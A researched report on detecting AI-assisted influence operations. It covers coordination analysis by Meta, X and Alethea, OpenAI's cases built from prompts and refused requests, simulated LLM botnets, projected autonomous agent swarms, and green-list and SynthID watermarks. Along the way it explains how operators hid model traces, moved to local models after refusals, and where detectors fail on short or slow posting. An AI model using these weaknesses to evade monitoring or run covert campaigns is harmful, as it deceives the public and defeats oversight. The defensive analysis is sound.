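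These accounts belonged together, although an investigator who grouped them by opinion would have seen two opposing camps. Most were created in batches on the same days, and no major news event explained the surges. The accounts used stolen profile pictures, in a few cases the same one. They posted almost entirely on weekdays, mostly between 9am and 6pm Eastern time. Both camps shared nearly all these features, so the signs of coordination remained after the accounts stopped promoting the same message.

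One of the network's accounts also published an out-of-place apology for "any confusion". When Alethea tried to reproduce it with several models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned exactly the same words. The same prompt did not always produce this message, and Alethea treated the match as suggestive evidence of which model the network used. Alethea mentioned at least one such leak but did not report a systematic count. The network would have published about 35,000 posts in 90 days, and a search for leaks would probably have found very few of its 400 accounts.

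X suspended at least 70 of them during the investigation. Neither the leak nor the shared behaviour revealed who ran the network.

### Which signals Meta cites

Platforms have evidence that outside researchers lack, such as records of log-ins, devices and advertising payments. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, regardless of what the accounts post. It calls such activity coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

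In its August 2026 report, Meta found generative AI in every influence operation it described, from profile pictures to automated production of text and video. But it credited its discovery of the operations to behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Its case summaries describe behaviour that had little to do with how the text was written.

| Network | Behaviour that connected the accounts | Use of AI |
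|---|---|---|
| Israeli firm, targeting several countries | Clusters of automated accounts commented on the network's main accounts | Comments |
| Russian operators, targeting Hungary | Dormant pages changed their names at the same time, just before the campaign | Articles |
| Operators in Ukraine and Bulgaria, targeting Europe and the United States | Different accounts posted identical narratives in quick succession | Articles |
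| Iranian operators, targeting Azerbaijan | Clusters of fake accounts boosted the network's own media brands | Images and video |

Meta did not cite a leaked refusal, a watermark or a text detector as the way it found the network in any of the report's nine numbered cases. It mentioned its own investigations in three cases and did not explain what had started the inquiry in five. The remaining case began with information from OpenAI and concerned a Russian operation that had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and given its fictitious analysts AI-generated faces and videos. The report mentions model traces throughout when describing what operators did, but at most one of the nine investigations is known to have started from them.

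Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) shows that Meta both receives tips from other technology companies and sends them. Information from another technology company led Meta to a network that Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. Meta also discovered a Russian operation aimed at sub-Saharan Africa and alerted OpenAI, which then found and removed the same operators' accounts.

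Coordination signals can also connect campaigns over several years. In 2022, Meta attributed the Russian operation Doppelganger to the company Social Design Agency. By 2026, people linked to the company were running smaller campaigns under new names. One used fake local news sites, and its advertisements sent readers through chains of redirects and restricted access by location, as Doppelganger's had in 2023 and 2024. Meta also found that Doppelganger had used the same contractor as a network run by ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state. Operators can use a model to change a campaign's writing style in seconds, but they need longer to find new suppliers and rebuild its infrastructure.

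Some operators already try to hide the technical connections between their accounts. The people behind an Iranian network of nearly 300 Instagram accounts disguised their location and devices, but Meta still connected the accounts by combining technical clues with shared behaviour. The operators returned after the takedown, but they gave up most of their elaborate personas and original posts and relied on comments, which made their accounts less convincing.

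Meta concluded in August that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI. Its cases support this only for the networks it caught, because any network its methods missed would not appear in its reports. Meta's policy also targets behaviour rather than content, which gives its investigators a reason to look for behavioural evidence and to describe their cases in those terms. The reports give no recall or false positive rate, so they can't show how well behaviour identifies these operations compared with other signals.

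### X's bot farm

X disclosed much less about the bot farm of around 200,000 accounts it announced in August 2026. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reported that X suspected the accounts were Chinese and thought 200 of them could manipulate debate about American AI and energy policy. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, X did not name the accounts, identify the operators or explain how it had linked them to China. It also gave no figures for the accounts' reach and did not explain what the accounts beyond those 200 were doing.

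Darren Linvill of Clemson searched for the 200 accounts in a university database that keeps posts from accounts X has suspended. His search for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, returned 90 posts, all from January, and he identified at least 59 of the accounts. None had received any engagement, and each had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. Many of the posts linked to genuine local news about electricity prices, and Linvill connected them to an operation that OpenAI had reported in June.

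Linvill called the disclosure a "non-story" because no real people had seen the posts. But he thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers, so the lack of an audience may mean that detection worked. X's announcement of the discovery received 3.2 million views, far more than the posts themselves.

The case provides little evidence about which traces expose an operation. Each account had only two or three posts, so outsiders would have had almost nothing to compare, and X may have relied on registration or device data. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every study he had seen of Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with an interest in building them. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs companies that depend on data centres. Linvill's search confirmed that some of the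 accounts existed, but it did not confirm X's total of 200,000.

### Simulated botnets

Investigators rarely have a complete list of a real botnet's members, so some researchers build their own botnets. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 1,907 real Reddit accounts from six news forums with 1,000 simulated accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The bots' task was to spread false claims about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, while discussing other news to blend in. The researchers matched the bots' profiles and posting frequency to those of real users, and let the model decide which posts to answer. They then tested 11 detection methods.

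| Evidence used | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 50.8% |
| Text and profile data | 67.6% |
| Profile data alone | 77.5% |
| Network of replies, combined with account features | 89.9% |

Labelling every account human would have been correct 65.6% of the time, which is more accurate than the method that used only text. The network of replies helped most, which supports the idea that relationships are harder to imitate than writing.

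The best method would still be a poor basis for suspending accounts. Its accuracy and its F1 score of 0.867 together imply that it caught about 96% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 13% of the humans. If bots made up 1% of a platform's accounts, only about 7% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

The simulation also made the network methods' task too easy. Qiao and colleagues collected the human posts before creating the bots, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot. A detector could learn to recognise bots by this one-way pattern. In three datasets of real bots, links from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of all links. When the researchers reversed some links in the simulation to imitate humans contacting bots, the accuracy of the two best methods initially fell. They expect people to interact with bots more often as bots become more convincing,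 which would make the one-way pattern even less useful for detection.

### Slower and more varied agents

The operations described so far mostly used models to write text or make images, while people or simple programs decided what the accounts did. Schroeder and colleagues warn about a more capable arrangement, a "malicious AI swarm" of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in different tones, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work on several platforms. Filippo Menczer, who studied fox8, is one of the article's 22 authors.

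Their argument challenges coordination analysis, which uses clustering methods to find accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. If each agent can choose its own timing, style and topics, those similarities become weaker. The agents could also learn to reproduce the statistical patterns of a genuine grassroots campaign, so that a cluster would no longer look unusual.

Quiet accounts are much harder to connect than busy ones because they have fewer targets in common. Suppose two bots each reply to n people chosen at random from the same list of M targets. On average, they will share n²/M targets. With a list of 500, two bots that each reply to 50 people will share an average of five targets, but two that each reply to ten will share only 0.2, so one-fifth of the activity produces one twenty-fifth of the overlap.

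But low activity only delays the evidence. A bot that replies to one new person a day will have replied to 50 people after 50 days, and its overlap with the other bots will be the same as if it had replied to all 50 in an afternoon. The accounts in Alethea's network averaged about one post a day, and their activity over several months still exposed them. Slow operations are therefore hardest to detect for investigators who can watch them only briefly.

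Accounts that post about unrelated subjects and targets have little in common, but they also do little to help defeat a particular candidate. The more specific an operation's goal, the more its accounts have to focus on the same people and events. An operation meant only to spread general distrust can vary its subjects and targets more, and coordination signals would probably be weakest there.

Scammers have already shown that accounts can work together with few visible connections. Meta removed a network of about 5,000 Instagram accounts in Uganda that impersonated charities. The accounts reached people through distressing videos rather than by following or messaging them, so they produced little of the connection data that Meta normally relies on. But the operators reused the same animals and footage, and each account linked to a payment service. Meta now looks for donation appeals combined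 with payment links and signs of coordination.

In the networks that investigators have caught, signs of coordination have remained more useful for detection than text. The Alethea accounts varied their wording and even their opinions, but not their creation dates or working hours. No comparable evidence exists for swarms. Schroeder and colleagues present much of their article as a projection, and Meta reported in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile groups use autonomous agents extensively at scale, though it had disrupted several networks that were experimenting with automated production and distribution.

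Schroeder and colleagues aim to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, because they don't expect any detector to stop every swarm. They want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination and submit their systems to public audits. Researchers would test detectors against simulated swarms before real ones appear. Users could choose to see warnings on posts that probably came from a swarm, and platforms would stop paying for the engagement those posts attract.

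Schroeder and colleagues also want stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, including ways to verify users while keeping them anonymous. This would make fake accounts more expensive regardless of how well the agents behave. But millions of people have no formal identification, dissidents may need to hide theirs, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. The most contentious proposal is to use clearly labelled defensive agents to answer propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues would allow this only under independent oversight, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent.

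### Researchers' loss of access

Yang and Menczer could map the fox8 botnet because Twitter then gave researchers free access to its data through an API. They used the API to search old posts, collect the bots' recent tweets, and list each bot's followers and the accounts it followed. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and they warned that it might no longer be possible to repeat the study or find similar botnets. Researchers can still read individual posts, but clustering needs data on thousands of accounts, most of which turn out to be irrelevant.

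As a partial substitute, Meta gives approved researchers an archive of formerly public material from networks it has removed, and publishes technical indicators that other investigators can search for. These help researchers and investigators study known operations and trace them to other sites. But the archive contains only networks that Meta has found, so it can't show how many Meta missed.

Linvill could check X's claim only because Clemson had saved posts from accounts that X later suspended. Otherwise, a suspension removes the evidence outsiders need to judge whether it was justified. Schroeder and colleagues call for researcher access that protects users' privacy, and for an international network of universities and civil society groups to pool evidence. They also want platforms to publish audited figures for bot traffic, which would help outsiders estimate the base rate.

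## What AI companies see in their own records

Researchers outside the platforms have lost much of the data they once used to find botnets. Model providers hold other evidence, called provider-side signals, that outsiders could never collect. An operator who uses a hosted model has to tell it what to write, and some operators also use it for office work. The provider's records can therefore contain plans, refused requests and progress reports that never appear on social media.

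### From a suspicious account to a public post

Most of these signals mean little alone, because ordinary users produce them too.

| Signal in the records | What it may indicate | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in one language, posts requested in another | A foreigner posing as a local | Translation, or life abroad |
| Connection through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location | A user in a country the provider blocks | Concern for privacy, or local censorship |
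| Several accounts with closely related prompts | A team with a shared task | Colleagues or classmates |
| Requests for large batches of short comments | Fake public support | Marketing |
| Refused requests | A plan to smear or harass someone | Fiction, research or clumsy wording |
| Uploaded work reports and instructions | The operation's targets, staff and methods | Reports from a legitimate communications job |

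OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia or China, so even ordinary users there need a VPN to use ChatGPT. Investigators learn more from details that contradict a user's cover story than from VPN use. In February 2026, OpenAI described accounts used to write emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company, apparently to recruit American officials and analysts. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China rather than the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong, and worked mostly during mainland business hours.

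A case from the same report shows how investigators combine signals. ChatGPT users in several countries were generating comments in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian under arrest in Argentina as the alleged leader of a cult. A user in Pakistan asked the model to help carry out instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user asked it to translate further instructions, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. These requests linked people whose log-ins came from different parts of the world. Some of their articles appeared on Facebook pages made to look like Argentine news outlets. Facebook listed the managers of these pages as being in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, three of the countries where OpenAI thought the ChatGPT users were working.

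The last step is to match generated text to public posts. An exact match on a 30-word comment almost certainly has a common source, whereas many people might independently write "well said". In the Rybar case, one prompt produced a batch of seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Anyone reading X would have seen six differently worded posts from six people. The most-viewed post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The same model wrote both for the same prompt, which suggests that an account's existing audience matters far more than how its posts are written.

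Investigators also have to check the order of events, because a user may have pasted an existing post into ChatGPT to translate it. In the Rudnev case, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online the next day under the name of a supposed Spanish-speaking journalist. Even when the text appeared in ChatGPT first, a match does not prove who controls the account that posted it. OpenAI could not establish how the Rybar texts reached the accounts that posted them, some of which also seemed to post material from elsewhere. The accounts could have belonged to the operator, to paying customers or to sympathisers.

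### A refused plan and its progress report

The most revealing case in the February report began with a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's plan had six parts:

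- negative comments about Takaichi
- complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents
- anger about the cost of living
- accusations of far-right sympathies
- anger about American tariffs
- praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped.

At the end of October, the user returned and asked the model to polish a progress report. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, omitting Inner Mongolia, and listed hashtags that the campaign had launched. One Japanese hashtag meant roughly "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found that it had appeared from late October on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about tariffs. In November, a more idiomatic version of the hashtag spread with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions.

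OpenAI's models don't appear to have generated any of this material, so a search for matching text would have found nothing. The investigators relied instead on the hashtag, the timing and the subjects of the memes. Strangers could have copied the hashtag, but it was so rare that they are unlikely to have made most of the posts.

The user's other reports helped connect older campaigns. One mentioned a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal information. The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Another report described a fake obituary for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America had covered the spread of such an obituary in 2023. An X account that used the hashtag against Takaichi in November 2025 had previously posted only in January, when it attacked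 a dissident and a human rights group that the user's reports also named as targets.

The user claimed that 300 people in one province were working on such operations, across more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI couldn't verify this. The user also gave some unflattering figures. Fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts had received over 300 shares or comments, and within days platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi. Someone reporting to a superior has little reason to invent failures, so these figures are more credible than the claims about the operation's size. They also help show how much of a campaign platforms catch, which outsiders usually can't measure.

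The refusal did not stop the campaign. The user's reports also described teams experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, so no American company would have a record of their requests.

### Comments on data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Users in both groups wrote in simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for short English comments.

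OpenAI named the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. In one request, they asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on reporting in a real regional newspaper. A reader who checked the links in the resulting posts would have found legitimate journalism, because the main deception was about who was posting.

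The same users also asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The public would see no obvious connection between comments about American electricity prices and insults against Li, but the provider could see in its records that both came from the same group of accounts. This makes it much less likely that the users were simply worried about electricity bills.

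The operators also asked ChatGPT to write and edit work reports. One report included a long analysis of Facebook, which gave investigators another platform to check. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The posts alone could hardly have supported such a specific conclusion.

The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. The prompts show that the operators left Xi out on purpose, which viewers can't tell from the cartoons alone. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with comments. The users' vocabulary resembled that of Chinese public security officials,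 but OpenAI could not identify the users' institution.

OpenAI also connected this group to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on signs of coordination. The accounts repeatedly interacted with those in the tariff campaign. Accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours, and every account that quoted it seemed fake and dated from late 2025. OpenAI noticed that one account also used some of the same images as an earlier operation, "Nine-emdash Line", but considered this too little to prove a connection.

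OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One on the Breakout Scale and found little engagement with either campaign. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* asked whether operations that achieved so little matter. The campaigns are poor evidence that foreign comments shaped American opinion about data centres, but they are better evidence of what the operators wanted and how they organised the work, since neither depends on anyone having read the posts.

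### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026, OpenAI reported on a group of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. Its operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The better ChatGPT followed that instruction, the less the posts would reveal about their origin, but OpenAI still had the instruction in its records.

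The institute's website had no such protection, because its articles didn't come from ChatGPT. One referred to Germany's former government as "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that the article was probably a machine translation. It also checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Brandt, a former American intelligence official at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

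ChatGPT's records also linked the institute to Telegram channels with different names and audiences. One operator wrote German posts for a channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three.

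A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not tell how they were connected to the Russian operators, because it could see only what those operators had typed or uploaded.

According to Brandt, the institute issued an angry statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings. The statement named no author and didn't address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. Outsiders can check the copied articles and question the listed experts, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of the prompts.

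### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". The records mattered most in this case, where operators rarely asked the model for anything they intended to publish.

The operators of "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

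Their reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. The centre published more than 60 articles (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). Much of this was original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A perfect AI-text detector would have cleared those articles because people wrote them. Leaked refusals and AI writing habits would not have helped either.

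The reports to the superior were about pay scales, hiring and dismissals. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, explains that OpenAI concluded from these details that the Russian group probably controlled the centre rather than merely working for it or watching it. The group directed the staff through an invented manager, Mia Clark. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, points out that the updates gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

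OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, one step below the top of the Breakout Scale and the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a supposed water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off the capital's supply. The government denied this. In Peru, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in the name of the education authorities, telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

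OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. News coverage can confirm that a story spread, but not that these operators started it. For some incidents, some of the evidence that they were involved therefore comes from their own reports, which they had a motive to embellish.

The same weakness affects attempts to identify the operators. They asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the propaganda network of the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed responsibility for stunts that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought expensive collars for his dogs. A group that takes credit for other people's work could have done so here, and Lautman reports that OpenAI could not determine whether the two were the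 same. In July 2026, the investigative group INPACT had found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the Central African Republic. Nobody has shown that those subscriptions were connected to "Dark Clark". Only providers can compare such invoices with their own billing records.

The Iranian operators wrote mostly in Persian and used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They also drafted pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also asked for batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. It thought the work resembled a commercial contractor's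 but could not identify the contractor or any client.

### Refused requests as alarms and as evidence

A refusal can be useful to an AI company even if the operator never publishes it. The company has the account, time and exact wording of the refused request, so it can look for related requests before any post appears. Outside researchers can start from a refusal only if the operator publishes it by mistake.

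OpenAI's reports give no sign that refusals often start its investigations. Its February, June and August reports give the origin of only two influence cases, one of which began with a lead from Meta and the other with a set of social media posts. In the other cases, a refusal could have prompted the investigation, but so could a tip or an automated check for unusual activity.

An alarm based on refusals alone would mostly flag people who have nothing to do with influence operations. Suppose that operators hold 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts, and that half of these have a political request refused in a given month. If one in 1,000 of the other accounts also has such a request refused, the alarm flags 500 operators' accounts and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 5% of the flagged accounts belong to operators.

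A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose the provider also looks for users who write in one language and request batches of comments in another, and that 60% of the flagged operators do this but only 1% of the other flagged users do. That leaves 300 operators' accounts and 100 others, so 75% of the list is operators. The improvement depends on the second signal being rare among innocent users who get refusals. If 10% of them fit it, because many work in international marketing, the list contains 300 operators' accounts and 1,000 others. Requiring both signals also misses 700 of the 1,000 operators' accounts.

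A user's request is better evidence of intent than the model's refusal. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi described its aims before it began, and would have revealed just as much if ChatGPT had agreed to help. In another case from the February report, a Russian operator had the model write an article supporting a Nobel Peace Prize for Angola's president, and told it that the article was meant to antagonise President Trump's team, a purpose readers might not have guessed. A refused request can also mislead, because a novelist or a researcher may ask for the same text as a propagandist.

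A model would have little reason to refuse some of the most revealing requests, such as polishing a progress report, translating instructions for a colleague or summarising a Telegram channel, because these are normal office tasks. In the Takaichi campaign, ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but the user later gave it the progress report, and investigators used the hashtag in that report to find the public posts. If the user had gone to another company after the refusal, OpenAI would have known the plan but might never have found the campaign. A provider that relied only on refusals to find operators would probably also miss much of the paperwork that exposed "Dark Clark".

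### How companies combine what they know

Operators often use several companies' models, so each company may hold only part of the evidence. The operator who wrote about Angola asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with the image generator in Google's Gemini, and later asked ChatGPT to alter a picture that Gemini seemed to have made. OpenAI could see those requests, but only Google could have seen the operator's activity in Gemini.

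Anthropic's 2025 influence-as-a-service case shows how companies can link operations by comparing evidence. In this commercial operation, Claude decided how each of more than 100 accounts should react to other people's posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) links it to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed report with making the connection possible. Without that comparison, the two operations would have looked like the work of separate actors, each using one company's model.

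Closing accounts does not necessarily end an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) lists activity by the influence operation STORM-2035 as "recidivist", meaning that the operators had come back. Other companies are more likely to recognise a banned operator who moves to their services if they know what that operator's activity looks like.

AI companies and social media platforms can find more by sharing information than either would alone. OpenAI saw one operation's requests for promotional posts. Brandt reports that Meta, following up OpenAI's information about the operation's Burke Institute, also found attempts to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic sites.

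Companies can help one another investigate without sharing conversations, because web addresses, hashtags and the names of public accounts are often enough for another company to begin its own search. Brandt argues that AI companies should report threats as routinely as social media companies have learned to, so that journalists, researchers and other firms can follow up. But operators can read these reports too, and a report detailed enough to help another company may also show them which habit gave them away. Sharing the evidence privately avoids that problem, but then the public can't check the companies' claims.

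### What the companies don't publish

AI companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic states that its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel activity it had identified, rather than typical misuse. Readers can therefore use the report to learn what operators are capable of, but not to estimate how most of them behave.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in about two and a half years, or roughly one a month, according to Bot Mutiny. This number can't show how common such operations are, because it would be low if few operators used ChatGPT, if OpenAI missed most of them, or if it described only a small selection. To tell these possibilities apart, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI investigated, how many it banned and how many bans it later reversed. The case reports reviewed here don't give these figures, so outsiders can't calculate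 the precision or recall of OpenAI's methods. The reports are also unlikely to include users whom OpenAI banned by mistake.

The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's June report concerned opposition to data centres, which the company needs, and false claims about its product. This doesn't make the findings false. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns and had little effect, which weakens the suspicion that it wanted to dismiss all criticism as foreign propaganda. However, OpenAI alone decided that the case deserved a report.

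Outsiders can check the public evidence in such a case by searching for the hashtag, comparing the copied articles or looking up when an account first appeared. They can't check whether a particular user wrote a particular prompt, or whether the company left out prompts that were evidence against its conclusion. An independent auditor could examine a sample of closed cases in confidence, including some the company never published, and report how often the evidence supported the company's decision.

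### The privacy cost

The records that expose operators also contain private information about them and their victims. In a scam case from the February report, OpenAI found that a user asking for tax advice had given their occupation as "scammer". This detail helped the investigation, but most people would expect nobody to read a conversation like that. The scammers had also used ChatGPT to write daily reports that identified their victims and estimated how much money they could take from each. OpenAI hid the victims' details in the excerpt it published, but its investigators had to see them first.

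Political users have particular reason to worry. A Russian exile who criticises the Kremlin and fears reprisals against relatives might write prompts in Russian, use a VPN and ask for English posts that don't reveal the author's nationality. The people promoting the Burke Institute did the same. The exile would probably not request comments for a dozen invented people, but an investigator might have to read the exile's conversations to find that out.

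In the example with 10 million accounts, an investigator who read the conversations of everyone with a refused political request would read those of about 10,000 innocent people to find 500 operators' accounts. If software applied the second signal first, the investigator would open 400 accounts, 100 of them innocent. This would greatly reduce human reading, but software would have to examine everyone's requests. It would also miss 200 of the operators' accounts, so a provider has to decide how many to miss in exchange for reading fewer private conversations.

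Wrongly suspecting a user is more serious when the company shares information about them with others. OpenAI shared information on both October cases with the relevant authorities, and Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. A wrongly suspected user could lose more than a ChatGPT account and might never learn why. Sharing only public account names and web addresses limits the damage, although even these can expose a dissident who writes under a pseudonym.

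People who object to such monitoring can run an open-weight model on their own computer, and so can operators.

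## Watermarks and stored outputs

A watermark puts evidence in the text itself rather than in a provider's private records. Anyone with the right key can test a public post for the watermark without learning who requested the text or what else that person asked for.

### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that later studies often use for comparison. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random. The watermark changes the scores just before each draw:

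1. A hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random, combines the previous token with a secret key.
2. The resulting number determines how the program splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process starts again with a new split.

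The split changes with the previous token, so no word is always green and readers don't notice particular words being overused. Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If green tokens start with half the probability, a δ of 2 raises their share to 88%. If one token is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", adding δ makes hardly any difference. The watermark is therefore concentrated where the model has several good choices.

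The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list for each position in the text and counts how many tokens are green. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, where the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, it calculates

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is how many standard deviations the number of green tokens lies above the average for text written without the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z was above 4, which happens by chance about once in 30,000 human texts. They tested the scheme on 200-token continuations of news articles, with half the vocabulary green. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Those it missed were mostly predictable passages, such as near-copies of human text that the model had memorised.

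### Short posts and pooled accounts

A typical social media post of 30 words has about 40 tokens. If 30 of them are green and γ is 0.5, z is (30 − 20)/√10, or about 3.2. Under the normal curve, about one human post in 1,300 would score that high. On a platform where people publish 100 million posts a day, the detector would wrongly flag about 78,000 of them. The normal curve is only a rough guide for so few tokens, and an exact calculation gives one in 900, or about 111,000 posts a day.

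Requiring a z-score above 4, or at least 33 green tokens out of 40, would cut the wrongly flagged posts to about 2,100 a day but miss many machine-written ones. If 80% of the model's tokens are green, as in the 2023 test, the detector would catch about 44% of 40-token posts. If only 60% are green, because the provider applies a weaker watermark or the wording is predictable, the detector would catch about 0.2%.

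Pooling posts works much better than testing them one at a time. Twenty posts of 40 tokens make 800 tokens, and if 60% of those are green, z is (480 − 400)/√200, or about 5.7. Chance would produce a score that high about once in 130 million tries. Each post alone would score about 1.3, which could easily be chance. The score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as much text doubles it.

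A platform can pool each account's posts, but in some operations each account posts very little. The accounts that Linvill identified in the bot farm on X had posted only two or three times each. An investigator would have to combine posts from different accounts, and choose those accounts for reasons unrelated to their green counts. The 20 greenest of 1,000 human-written posts would have a pooled z of about 11 through selection alone.

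Investigators therefore have to identify suspect accounts first, using shared links, targets or creation dates. Their list also has to be fairly accurate, because z would drop from 5.7 to 2.8 if half of the 20 posts came from genuine users who don't use the model.

Repeated phrases can also cause false positives in political posts. If the last token of a slogan happens to be green after the token before it, it will be green every time someone repeats the slogan. Supporters who share slogans and hashtags could score highly without using a model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once, which an investigator would need to do across the whole pool of posts.

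### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind built for Google's chatbot Gemini. It uses a different way of choosing words, which runs candidate tokens through a knockout tournament.

In a small version with three rounds, the model draws eight candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, possibly with repeats. The program pairs them at random. A secret function, which depends on the key and the previous four tokens, gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The higher score in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. The next two rounds use new functions, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector recalculates these scores for a finished text and averages them, since marked text has more 1s than chance would produce.

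Unlike the green list, this method can leave the model's average choice of words unchanged. For example, suppose a one-round tournament draws two candidates from a model that would write "grey" with probability p and "overcast" otherwise. Both candidates are "grey" with probability p². One of each appears with probability 2p(1 − p), and each word wins half of those contests, averaged over many keys. The total probability of "grey" is therefore p² + p(1 − p), which equals p.

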